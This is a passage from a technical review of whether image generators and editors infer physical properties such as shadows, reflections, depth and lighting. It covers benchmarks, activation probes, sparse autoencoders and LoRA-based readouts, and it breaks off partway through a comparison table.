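For each edit, people marked the regions where physical effects should appear. GPT-5 wrote four or five yes-or-no questions about them, and people reviewed the questions. GPT-5 also answers the questions about each edited image, and the score is the percentage of its answers that match the reference answers. The table gives scores overall and for three of the eight subcategories.

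| Editor | Light propagation | Reflection | Causality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 63.0 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 60.5 | 70.3 | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 62.7 | 65.8 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 63.0 | 62.9 | 49.0 | 58.3 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 55.0 | 57.5 | 38.1 | 48.9 |

Even for the best editors, about a third of the questions got the wrong answer. But the scores depend on GPT-5, which acts as the judge. If it answered at random, every editor would score about 50%, so its mistakes shrink the differences between editors' scores as well as adding noise. GPT-5 was among the models that did little better than chance in the shadow test by Morita and colleagues, scoring 54%. PICABench's questions are narrower, which should make them easier, but GPT-5 receives an enlarged crop of the marked region, which may leave out the lamp or the other shadows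 it would need for comparison.

Pu and colleagues compared their scores with a ranking based on human preferences. The two agreed more closely when the judge was stronger and received the marked regions. People also often miss errors in shadows and reflections, so this agreement is better evidence that the scores measure plausibility than that they measure accuracy. GPT Image 1.5, which leads on this benchmark, came last at switching the lamp on in the lamp benchmark.

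### Adding an object to a scene with a known answer

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysInsert*, test editors on adding an object to a room. For each of 400 cases, they render a scene with and without the object, keeping the camera, lights and everything else the same. The editor receives the render without the object, a reference picture of the object and an instruction about where to put it. They compare the editor's result with the render that includes the object.

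| Editor | Overlap with correct position | Depth error | Physical plausibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 48% | 0.21 | 3.48 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 32% | 0.31 | 3.17 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 44% | 0.22 | 2.94 |
| PhysInsert | 56% | 0.12 | 3.52 |

Overlap is the area that the painted and correct objects share, as a percentage of the area they cover together. A reasonable placement can score low as well as a wrong one, because an instruction such as "on the table" allows many positions. The depth error is the average difference in estimated distance over the region of the correct object, as a fraction of the correct distance. Another network estimates both distances, so its errors affect the score.

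GPT-5.5 gives the plausibility score by comparing the edit with the rendered answer. It checks support, contact, shadows, reflections and perspective, and is instructed to ignore the object's size. An object that floats without support gets the lowest score, 1. Having the correct image for comparison should make judging easier than in PICABench, though the judge could still miss a shadow that points the wrong way.

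PhysInsert, the researchers' own system, is Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 with an added geometry component and further training on similar rendered pairs. This gives it an advantage in the test, although the test scenes are new to it. It placed objects much better than Nano Banana Pro, but its lead in plausibility was within the margin of error.

Subtracting one rendered image from the other shows where the object's shadows and reflections should change the room. Gong and colleagues used these difference maps to train their system but did not score the editors on them separately. A separate score would test an editor's physical inference more directly because it would leave out the object itself.

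### Testing the detectors

PICABench and PhysInsert test editors. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) instead tests detectors, which report whether a finished image breaks a physical rule. The researchers rendered 500 scenes in one correct version and ten matched versions, each with one violation. The violations include a missing shadow, a shadow in the wrong direction, a missing reflection, a floating object and an object that wrongly appears in front of another.

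They trained three vision-language models on 300 of the scenes and scored them with macro-F1. For each violation, F1 combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the ten violations and the correct images. The models scored between 64.0% and 67.8% on new scenes made in the same way, and people scored 82%.

The researchers then tested one detector, based on LLaVA-1.5, on two harder sets. With unfamiliar shapes, materials and lighting, its score fell from 64.0% to 52.4%. With scenes like the training scenes but violations produced in a different way, it fell to 40.8%. For example, the researchers can make a shadow point the wrong way by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering. A detector that has learned to look for the edges of a pasted shadow will miss a wrong shadow made by moving the light.

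In an earlier trial, the same detector found 99% of floating objects but only 39% of missing reflections and 12% of shadows in the wrong direction. It recognised most of those shadows as violations but put them in a closely related category, so the figure is low partly because the labels divide errors so finely. Still, a detector that works well on floating objects may be unreliable for testing an editor's reflections.

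### What a wrong or right edit can show

Suppose an editor adds a vase in front of a mirror and paints the reflection in the wrong place. The editor may not have computed the mirror's position. It may have represented the position in its activations but not used it to place the reflection. Or it may have used the right position and drawn the result badly, because the reflection is small or the denoising went wrong. The picture alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

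Changing the task can narrow down the possible explanations for an error. When Rückerl prompted Qwen to draw the horizon, it drew a level line through the middle of the image, even though the checkerboards it painted implied an accurate horizon. So the editor had information about the horizon that it failed to use when prompted to draw it directly.

Describing the correct result in the instruction also helps, because the editor then has less to infer. In PICABench, this raised Qwen-Image-Edit's causality score from 49.0 to 66.4, which suggests that it could draw many of the effects but had not inferred that they should occur. Its reflection score rose only from 62.9 to 64.6, which could be because the editor has trouble drawing reflections or because a reflection's exact position is hard to specify in words.

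An editor may produce a correct reflection by using a learned visual regularity. On a shiny floor, it could often succeed by flipping the object upside down and fading it. This works for a flat poster that faces the camera, but not for a table seen from above, whose reflection should show the underside of the tabletop. Flipping also can't satisfy a prompt in *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult images, that asks for a picture showing only the front half of a bicycle directly while a puddle reflects the whole bicycle and its rider. Seedream got this right and GPT-Image-2 did not. One success shows that Seedream can compose such a picture, but not that it does so reliably or with accurate geometry.

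Matched pairs of photographs are a more systematic way to test whether an editor is inferring something about the scene or repeating a regularity. Suppose an editor adds a chair to ten rooms with a lamp on the left and draws every shadow to the right. It may have inferred the lamp's position, or it may always draw shadows to the right. If researchers photograph the same ten rooms with the lamp on the right, an editor that always draws shadows to the right will get all ten wrong. If the shadows switch sides, something about the lighting must have caused the change, because nothing else differed.

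The editor could still be copying the direction of nearby shadows without locating the lamp. Another pair could test this by keeping the lamp in place and removing the other objects and their shadows. A third could add a step to the floor, where the chair's shadow should bend. To pass all of these tests, the editor would need to combine the light's position with the floor's shape, which is much harder to explain by a single shortcut.

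The drawing task should also be similar in both members of a pair. If one shadow falls on a plain floor and the other on a patterned rug, a difference in quality may have nothing to do with the light. Given the results of Esfahani and colleagues, researchers should also change the same physical fact in more than one way. Moving a real lamp in some pairs and re-rendering the scene in others would make it less likely that the editor is responding to a trace of how they made the images.

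## Reading and changing the internal activity of image generators

Matched photographs can show that an edited shadow depends on the light, but not what the network computed to produce it. Activation probes and interventions can help find that out. Nearly all research using these methods is on text-to-image generators, which make a picture from a written prompt, but many editors, including Qwen-Image-Edit, build on such generators.

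### How to fit an activation probe

To fit an activation probe for depth, researchers take four steps:

1. They run the network on many images and record the activations at one layer and one denoising step.
2. They fit a linear map from the activations to the known depth at each point.
3. They test the map on images that they left out of the fitting.
4. They repeat the procedure on controls, to find out how well such a map can do without a scene model.

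The linear map is

d̂(p) = w · a(p)

where a(p) is the list of activations at position p on the layer's grid, w is a list of weights and d̂(p) is the predicted depth. Fitting chooses the weights that bring the predictions closest to the labels. The same weights apply at every position, so the activation probe cannot learn a separate rule for each part of the picture.

The controls are needed because a layer may hold more than a thousand numbers at each position, and some weighted sum of them could correlate with depth by chance. One control is an untrained network with the same design but random weights. This network still mixes its input and passes it on, so if an activation probe works equally well on it, the probe's success is not evidence of anything produced by training.

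Another control fits the same kind of map to the compressed image, which is the network's input, to check Li and colleagues' condition that the property can't already be read from that input. This control matters especially for light, because *LGTM* (2026) identifies a single channel of Stable Diffusion's compressed image as the key to controlling light. An activation probe for lighting could therefore succeed partly by reading that channel. For video generators, by contrast, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that predictions of physical plausibility from the compressed video alone were no more accurate than chance.

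Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for activation probes. Working with language models, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A powerful probe may do well on both, and so have low selectivity. For images, researchers could assign a made-up depth to each type of object, such as 2 for every chair and 5 for every lamp. If a probe learned these as easily as real depths, it might be predicting the real depths just by recognising the objects.

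### Depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for a representation of depth inside Stable Diffusion v1, which had learned from images without depth data. They generated 1,000 images from different prompts, using 15 denoising steps for each. The scenes weren't real, so their depth couldn't be measured, and the researchers used pseudo-labels from two other networks. MiDaS estimated the relative depth in each finished image, and TRACER marked the main foreground object. The researchers discarded images that were corrupted, explicit or violent, images without a sense of depth, such as black-and-white comics, and images in which TRACER found no object. That left 617 images, 246 for fitting and 371 for testing.

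They fitted activation probes to the network's 16 self-attention layers, in which each position gathers information from all the others, with a separate probe for each layer and step. They scored the foreground predictions by

overlap = 2 × (area in both masks) / (area of one mask + area of the other)

which is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share nothing. For depth, they used the root-mean-square error. MiDaS gives only relative depth, so this error is not a distance in metres.

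| Source of the activations | Step | Foreground overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's denoising network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion's denoising network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained network, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The figures for the denoising network at step 15 are averages over layers in its second half. The autoencoder's figures come from a self-attention layer that processes the compressed image.

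The untrained network did much worse, so the network's design can't explain the result. By the last step, most of the foreground mask can be recovered from the autoencoder's activations, so the denoising network's high overlap at that step is only modest evidence of a scene model. The depth result passes the autoencoder control much more clearly, and at step 5 both results do. Chen and colleagues did not run a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. They argue that the activation probes are unlikely to have relied on particular kinds of object because the images varied so widely, from people and furniture to vehicles and machinery.

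Convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring positions, gave weaker results than self-attention layers. They improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, so a small neighbourhood covered much of the picture. This fits the idea that inferring depth requires information from the whole image.

The layout became readable early. In one example, the activation probe outlined the main object at step 2, and in another it recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5. The partly denoised images still looked like noise to a person at these steps, and MiDaS could not estimate the room's depth from them until step 11. But MiDaS learned from clean photographs, so this comparison partly measures its difficulty with noise. A fairer test would give MiDaS the network's estimate of the clean image at each step, which may already contain the same layout. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image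 Diffusion Models* (2026) also found coarse layout in the activations of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 at early steps, although it relied on pictures of the activations.

### Moving an object by changing the activations

To test whether the network uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move objects by changing only the activations. They took the foreground mask of each test image and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in an image 512 pixels wide. Then they ran the generator again with the same prompt and the same starting noise. During the first five steps, they paused it at the self-attention layers in the second half of the network, adjusted the activations until the activation probe predicted the shifted mask, and let the network continue from there. Changes at later steps had little effect on the objects' positions.

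They made five shifts for each of the 371 test images, or 1,855 in total. The main object's mask in the new images had a median overlap of 0.69 with the shifted mask, compared with 0.46 for the original mask. So the objects tended to move towards their new positions, but did not match them perfectly. The original mask's overlap is well above zero because large objects still cover part of their old position after a shift. For example, a square 300 pixels wide has an overlap of 0.44 with its old position after moving 100 pixels both horizontally and vertically.

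For depth, the researchers shifted the whole depth map and changed all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median error between the shifted map and the depth of the new image was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original image.

These results are much stronger evidence than the activation probes alone that the network uses the information the probes read. If the later layers had ignored that information, the pictures would not have changed to match it. The comparison was only with unaltered images, though, not with images produced by random changes of the same size to the activations. A random change would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place, but measuring its effect would show how much of the improvement comes just from disturbing the network.

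A harder problem is that the change could work by another route. At each position, the gradient that tells the researchers how to adjust the activations is

gradient = s(p) × w

where s(p) is a single number that depends on the error in the prediction. Every channel that has a nonzero weight therefore changes, whatever that channel represents. Suppose one channel follows depth, and another follows whether a patch belongs to the main object. Near patches usually do belong to it, so fitting might give both channels positive weights, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Making a patch "nearer" then also makes it more like part of the object. If the later layers use only the second channel, the object appears in the new place and the measured depth changes with it, although nothing used the depth channel.

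The optimisation method can make this worse. Plain gradient steps would change the two channels in the ratio 9 to 1. Chen and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each channel, so its first step changes both by the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that the network arranges the picture using something in the altered activations that is closely tied to depth. It is weaker evidence that the network uses depth itself.

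The intervention also supplies much of the expected result, because the shifted depth map already contains the object's outline. A network could follow this outline without computing any of its consequences. In a smaller experiment, the researchers added a second object to the depth map and moved it further away. The new object appeared further away, sometimes blurred, and in one case also smaller. But the researchers had shrunk the object in the depth map to respect perspective, so its size is not evidence that the network had computed perspective. A more demanding test would be to change an object's depth in the activations and predict an effect somewhere else, such as how far its shadow reaches along the floor.

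### Seven questions about real photographs

Chen and colleagues studied pictures that the network generated, but an editor has to infer the properties of a scene from a photograph. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied a task closer to this in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*. They gave networks real photographs with human or measured annotations and asked seven yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions, such as whether two regions are on the same plane or made of the same material, and whether one region is the shadow of the other or supports it.

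For each region, they averaged the activations over its area to get a list of numbers, v. For questions whose answer does not depend on the order of the regions, a linear classifier answered yes when

w · |v_A − v_B| + b > 0

For support and depth, where order matters, they used the signed difference v_A − v_B. They fitted each classifier on pairs from 400 photographs, used another 100 to choose the best layer and settings, and tested it on 160 to 1,000 more. With Stable Diffusion, they first added noise to the photograph, because the network takes a noisy image as input. They chose the best amount of noise along with the layer and settings.

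The table gives the AUC as a percentage, so guessing would score 50. OpenCLIP and the two DINO networks analyse images instead of generating them. VQGAN is an older image generator.

| Question | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 | VQGAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 92.3 | 91.4 | 94.5 | 81.3 | 96.3 |
| Perpendicular planes | 71.8 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
| Same material | 78.7 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 83.6 |
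| Support | 90.6 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Object and its shadow | 94.9 | 92.2 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 95.4 |
| Parts of one partly hidden object | 81.2 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 78.4 | 84.8 |
| Which region is further away | 99.2 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 99.6 |

Stable Diffusion was weakest on material, partly hidden objects and perpendicular planes. In one failure, its classifier did not identify two pieces of fabric as the same material. Zhan and colleagues note that a low score could mean either that the network models the property poorly or that a linear classifier cannot extract it. In *Generative Models: What Do They Know?* (2023), Du, Kolkin and colleagues retrained generators slightly to draw maps of scene properties. They argue that linear readouts do poorly in general.

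The high scores also need careful interpretation, because the questions differ in difficulty. The depth question used only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. In a photograph of a room, regions lower in the picture are often nearer, so a classifier could use position to judge depth. The shadow question asked whether a shadow belonged to one object or another. An object's own shadow usually touches it, so a classifier could do well by detecting that two regions are close together, without any information about the light. Testing a classifier that receives only the positions and sizes of the regions would show how high a score such shortcuts can produce.

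For every property, the best activations in Stable Diffusion came from the same group of layers in the second half of the network. The best amount of noise ranged from level 20 out of 1,000 for material to 360 for planes. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that layout appears early, because the network in that study was building a scene from noise. Zhan and colleagues instead added noise to a finished photograph, which can only hide information.

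DINOv2 scored about as well as Stable Diffusion on most questions, although it doesn't generate images. A network can evidently acquire readable information about depth and shadows without needing it to generate images. The same information in a generator could therefore be a by-product of other processing. Zhan and colleagues did not intervene to test whether it affects the images Stable Diffusion generates.

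### Splitting activations into features

To fit an activation probe, a researcher has to choose a property in advance and obtain labels for it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns. In a common version,

z = max(0, Ea + e) and â = Dz + c

where a is the original list, z is a much longer list in which most entries are zero, and â is the reconstruction. E, e, D and c are learned. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the activations. Researchers guess what a feature represents by looking at the images where it is most active. To intervene, they make the feature stronger or weaker while the generator runs.

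*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to FLUX.1, from the same family as the FLUX.1 Kontext editor, and used some of the resulting features to steer the model's images. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied a related method, the transcoder, to FLUX.1. A transcoder predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input, which makes it easier to trace how one feature influences another.

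Mazur and colleagues found a feature in a middle layer that was active on mirror-like reflections in water and glass, whatever object was reflected. Another was active along the edges of shadows, and a third over whole cast shadows, such as the shadow of a monitor on a desk. They suggest that the network's middle layers represent the scene geometrically. However, they identified each feature from only the five prompts, out of 100,000, that activated it most. In such a small sample, a feature for any sharp boundary between bright and dark areas could look like a shadow-edge feature. Testing the feature on a wall painted with a dark, shadow-shaped stripe would help to distinguish the two.

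Their main interventions concerned objects and colours. FLUX.1 often paints a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Across eight such prompts, the unmodified model produced the requested colour in 36% of images. Suppressing a feature for red raised this to 56%. Also suppressing three features that fed into it raised the figure to 82% but destroyed the object in 14% of images. When the researchers chose the three extra features by a cruder method, the intervention destroyed 76% of the objects. Changing a picture is therefore easy, and researchers have to check that the rest of it stays intact.

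Another experiment shows why a failed intervention is weak evidence that a network doesn't use a feature. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that was active on the word "dog" and had negative links to cat features. Inverting this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in only 3% of images. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of images. Similarly, if a network determines a shadow from several features at once, changing one of them may have no visible effect.

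In FLUX.1, the effect also depended on when features were suppressed. Suppressing the features for a cat during the first two of the model's four denoising steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

The tracing is also incomplete, covering only 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. For features in the image part of the network, earlier features in a trace accounted for 46% of the activity and error terms for 30%. The method could in principle show whether a shadow feature depends on features for a lamp and the object in front of it. Such a dependence would be much better evidence of physical inference than a feature that is active on shadows.

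A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still be useless for finding features. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two other recent generators. One explained 99.97% of the variation in the activations, but only 1.5% of its features were active in a large sample.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether single features could change a chosen region, for example to make a table wooden. They selected a feature by comparing a written description with the image patches that activated it, and added its direction to the activations inside the region:

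a′ = a + strength × direction

The 1,000 test cases covered colour, material, texture, local appearance, and local state or geometry. The best sets of features achieved between 78% and 86% of the improvement from a more complex direction, which the researchers had built by comparing the original image with a target image. However, they measured improvement by how well the region matched the description according to SigLIP 2, the same network they had used to select the features. They also used this score to choose the best strength for each case. The results show that a single feature can make a table look wooden, but establishing that the generator stores how wood reflects light would require checking whether the highlights on the table also change correctly.

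Researchers have studied gloss more closely, but in a much smaller setting. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) trained a StyleGAN2 network on 10,080 images of painted objects that varied in gloss, painting style, shape, colour and lighting. Without gloss labels, the network learned to control gloss mainly through one of the 16 layers of its latent code, and style through another.

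The researchers got this result only after correcting the data. In an existing dataset, each level of gloss came from a different hand-painted sphere, and a first network showed signs of grouping images by their brushstrokes instead of their gloss. They fixed this by applying the same strokes at every level. On the original data, an activation probe for gloss could also have scored well by detecting brushstrokes.

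### The missing evidence on light

In 2023, Chen and colleagues named lighting as a subject for future work, but researchers have hardly studied it in this way since. Most recent work on the activations of FLUX and Qwen generators traces how they process the prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses interventions to follow object identity through the layers. *TexTailor* (2026) analyses which blocks respond to colours, numbers and positions in the prompt. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) fits activation probes for the prompt's content and finds that probes, including more powerful ones, recover less of it in deeper layers.

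The most direct study of light is *PractiLight* (Erel, Dabral and colleagues, 2025), which used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers took 100 pairs of images, with each pair showing one scene under two different lights. For each image, they worked backwards to find starting noise from which the model could reproduce it. While the model reproduced the first image, they replaced the activations in one type of layer with those from the second. This intervention, called activation patching, has an advantage over changes built using gradients, because the inserted activations come from a real run of the network.

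The result came closest to the second image when Erel and colleagues replaced activations in self-attention layers, especially in the second half of the network. They conclude that these layers represent light best. But they measured similarity with general image-comparison networks and did not check shadows or light directions separately. Also, both images show the same scene, so a layer that carried a complete copy of the second image would do very well. The experiment shows which layers carry the difference in light, but not whether they separate light from everything else. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's more general warning that patching activations shows a causal contribution in a particular set-up, not the whole algorithm.

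Erel and colleagues also examined how strongly each position draws on the others in self-attention. In two scenes, a point in a reflection drew heavily on the light source or the reflected object in the early denoising steps, and later drew more on areas with similar content. In one FLUX.1 image of a lamp shining on a toy ball, they started from the patches around the lamp, which were the most strongly linked to the word "light", and followed the links outwards. The links spread over the scene much as light would. Nearby patches often draw on each other for other reasons, so one would also have to check whether the links stop at an object that blocks the light.

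A more decisive experiment could use an open editor such as FLUX.2 dev and the Multi-Illumination photographs, whose flash directions are known. Researchers could ask the editor to paint a grey ball in each photograph, fit a linear probe to the editor's activations, and test whether it predicts the flash direction in rooms left out of the fitting. The probe would need to do better than the same kind of linear map fitted to the compressed photograph.

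Researchers could replace some of the editor's activations with those from the same room under another flash, then measure whether the shading on the ball changes to match the other flash. They should leave the activations at the ball's position unchanged, because replacing those could copy the shading from the other picture. If the shading still changes to match, the editor must have used information about the light from elsewhere in the room.

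## Retraining a generator slightly so that it draws depth, normals and albedo

A depth map is a picture, with near surfaces in one shade and far ones in another. Researchers can therefore try to make an image generator draw the map through its ordinary decoder, instead of fitting a separate activation probe. If a tiny change to the generator is enough, the argument goes, the depth information must largely have been there already, because such a small change could not have supplied it. The argument weakens as the change grows. Researchers have tried changes ranging from adding one fixed list of numbers to a latent code to retraining an entire network.

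### Offsets to StyleGAN's latent code

The smallest change leaves all the weights alone. StyleGAN draws a picture G(w) from a latent code w, which can take a different value at each layer. Bhattad and colleagues showed that adding an offset to the code makes StyleGAN draw a map of the same scene:

depth map = G(w + d)

The offset d is the same for every bedroom that the network generates. Normals, albedo and shading each have an offset of their own.

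To find the depth offset d, the researchers generated about 2,000 pictures of bedrooms and ran ZoeDepth, a network trained to estimate depth, on each one. A program then adjusted d until the depth maps StyleGAN drew matched ZoeDepth's as closely as possible. This took less than two minutes, and about 200 bedrooms were often enough. The same offset has to work for every bedroom, so it cannot contain the layout of any of them. The layout in each map must therefore come from StyleGAN.

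StyleGAN's depth maps were closer to ZoeDepth's than those of several other estimators were, but this comparison favours StyleGAN because ZoeDepth's maps had guided the search. Its normals were about 60% further from the reference than those of three earlier estimators. More surprisingly, in the researchers' examples, multiplying StyleGAN's albedo and shading maps together gave a closer match to the original picture than multiplying the maps that had guided the search, even though the researchers had searched for the two offsets separately.

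As a control, the researchers searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture, but found none. So an offset cannot make StyleGAN draw arbitrary images. But the latent code rescales whole channels, which makes it hard to move things across the picture regardless of what the network has learned. The method also found offsets that mark beds, pillows or lamps, so part of the depth map could come from recognising objects. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would show how large that part is.

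Other offsets change the lighting but still produce an ordinary picture. *StyLitGAN* (Bhattad and Forsyth, 2022) found them using a network that splits each picture into albedo, shading and gloss. The search favoured offsets that changed the shading a lot but the albedo very little, and each offset had to have a recognisably different effect. Bhattad and Forsyth kept 16 of many candidates. Two of these tend to switch on bedside lamps, and another strengthens the light from the window. The layout of the room stays almost the same, with small shifts in geometry.

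The search used no information about lamps, and lamps stand in different places in different rooms. One offset can light them all only if StyleGAN's activations distinguish lamps, or something closely associated with them, from the rest of the room. However, StyleGAN's training photographs probably included bedrooms with lamps on and off, so the offset may just select a kind of picture that was in the training data. Bhattad and Forsyth judged realism by eye and did not measure whether the light on the walls fits the lamp's position. Users also can't choose which lamp to switch on.

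Bhattad and colleagues combined the lighting and normals offsets to test whether the normals stay the same when the light changes, as they should. Across 214 rooms under 16 lightings, the normals from dedicated estimators shifted by about 8 degrees on average, while StyleGAN's shifted less. This stability is weaker evidence than accuracy would be, because the normals offset takes the code far from those of ordinary photographs, and a lighting offset may have little effect on anything there.

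### Low-rank adaptation

Nobody had found such convenient offsets for diffusion models, so Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, used LoRA. A layer normally multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W. LoRA adds a second term:

o = Wa + W_u W_l a

W_l has only a few rows, and W_u has the same number of columns, called the rank. At rank 2, W_l reduces the activations to two weighted sums, and W_u adds two fixed patterns to the output in proportion to those sums. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million weights, while the rank-2 addition contains 4,000. The second term is zero when training starts, so at first the network behaves as it did before.

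Du and colleagues added these matrices to Stable Diffusion's attention layers. The adapted network draws the map from a photograph in a single step. At rank 2, the matrices held about 400,000 numbers, or 0.04% of the model's weights, and the network still drew good normals. It was most accurate at rank 8, where the matrices came to 0.17%.

The researchers obtained recognisable normals with as few as 250 labelled images. With 4,000, the mean error on real photographs fell from 27.7 to 20.3 degrees. A linear activation probe like the one Chen and colleagues used for depth improved only from 29.1 degrees with 250 images to 28.2 with 16,000. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is spread across many layers, while each linear probe reads only one layer.

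They also adapted other kinds of generator, training them on pseudo-labels from dedicated estimators. The table shows how much the maps differed from those pseudo-labels on generated images, and how the researchers themselves rated the maps. The depth column shows the percentage of pixels whose depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the pseudo-label.

| Generator and training images | Normals error | Depth within 1.25× | Albedo error | Shading error | Maps rated high quality |
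|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN, faces | 20.0° | 62% | 0.035 | 0.011 | Albedo, shading |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 16.9° | 91% | 0.028 | 0.011 | All but depth |
| StyleGAN-XL, faces | 15.3° | 94% | 0.029 | 0.013 | All but depth |
| StyleGAN2, bedrooms | 13.9° | 67% | 0.027 | 0.007 | All |
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | 24.1° | 38% | 0.107 | 0.012 | None |
| Stable Diffusion, one step | 16.6° | 53% | 0.049 | 0.012 | All |
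| Stable Diffusion, many steps | 21.4° | 41% | 0.088 | 0.010 | All |

The one failure was StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of object. The same design worked on faces with an adapter of the same size, so neither the design nor the adapter can fully explain the failure. Du and colleagues blame the poor quality of the network's pictures. But poor pictures also make the pseudo-labels less reliable, because the estimators have to find depth in malformed objects.

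Du and colleagues based their ratings on more than these numbers. The failed network has about the same shading error as networks whose shading maps they rated highly, so shading error can't be used to distinguish a good map from a failed one. The failed network's depth score is also only slightly below that of Stable Diffusion with many steps.

Du and colleagues also report that better generators produce better maps. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. For the three face generators, FID fell from 9.6 for VQGAN to 3.6 for StyleGAN2 and 2.2 for StyleGAN-XL, and the errors in normals and depth fell too. But albedo did not improve from StyleGAN2 to StyleGAN-XL, and shading got slightly worse at each step. Three networks that also differ in design are too few to establish a general link. A comparison of three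 versions of Stable Diffusion 1 is better controlled because they share the same design, and the normals again improved as the images did.

To test whether the adapter alone could learn to draw normals, the researchers trained the same adapter on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights. This copy failed to draw usable normals, so the adapter depends on something the network learned from images.

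### Retraining the whole network

In *Marigold*, Ke, Qu and colleagues (2025) retrained all the weights of Stable Diffusion's denoising network and left only the autoencoder unchanged. The network receives the compressed photograph alongside a noisy compressed depth map, and learns to remove the noise from the map. Training took less than three days on one graphics processor and used 74,000 computer-generated images of rooms and driving scenes, for which the renderer supplies exact depth. The retrained network also works on many other kinds of picture. Ke and colleagues describe their method as extracting knowledge from the generator. Du and colleagues object that when all the weights can change, the ability to perceive depth might come from the retraining.

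The most accurate system, Vision Banana, is a further-trained version of a commercial editor. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) continued training Nano Banana Pro on its original data, mixed with a small proportion of vision tasks such as depth, normals and segmentation. The user specifies in a written prompt which map to draw and in which colours.

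Vision Banana's depth maps give distances in metres. The researchers first convert a distance d to a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

A distance of one metre becomes 0.17, ten metres 0.75 and a hundred metres 0.99, so nearby distances take up most of the scale. This number sets a colour on a path from black to white, and a program can convert the colour back into metres. In one test, on a researcher's phone photograph of a temple in Kyoto, Vision Banana estimated the distance to one point as 13.7 metres, while an online map gave 12.9.

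On average over four datasets, Vision Banana's distance estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 92.9% of pixels, compared with 91.8% for Depth Anything 3, a leading specialist model. Its average error for indoor normals was 15.5 degrees, compared with 16.6 for the specialist Lotus-2. It also kept its ability to make pictures. People preferred its edits to Nano Banana Pro's 47.8% of the time, and its images from written prompts 53.5% of the time. Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had internal representations suited to these tasks, and that the extra training made them usable.

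The Vision Banana paper does not report scores for Nano Banana Pro before this training, so we can't tell how much the training improved its results. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (Liu, Lin and Chen, 2026) tested three other editors without retraining, by prompting them to turn photographs into depth or normal maps. On a set of indoor photographs, FireRed-Image-Edit's normals had a mean error of 17.7 degrees, against 17.8 for Vision Banana and 20.9 for Marigold, but its median error was larger than Vision Banana's, at 11.1 degrees against 8.9. Qwen-Image-Edit's mean error was 20.5 degrees, close to the 20.2 in *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026).

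LongCat-Image-Edit drew the best depth maps of the three on the same photographs, but its normals had a mean error of 68 degrees because it often drew stylised pictures instead of normal maps. The prompt often didn't produce the right format, so the score is weak evidence of what LongCat had inferred about the surfaces.

If an editor can draw depth or normal maps from a prompt alone, that does not prove it learned geometry purely from ordinary pictures. Such maps circulate online, and some may have been in its training data. Developers also deliberately train image models to produce them. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of Qwen-Image trained separately to draw depth, with the depth estimator DepthPro as the teacher model.

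### Did the training reveal depth or teach it?

| Method | What changes | Labelled images | Source of depth labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN offsets | The latent code only | About 200 to 2,000 | Another estimator |
| LoRA on Stable Diffusion | 0.04% to 0.17% extra weights | 250 to 4,000 | Another estimator |
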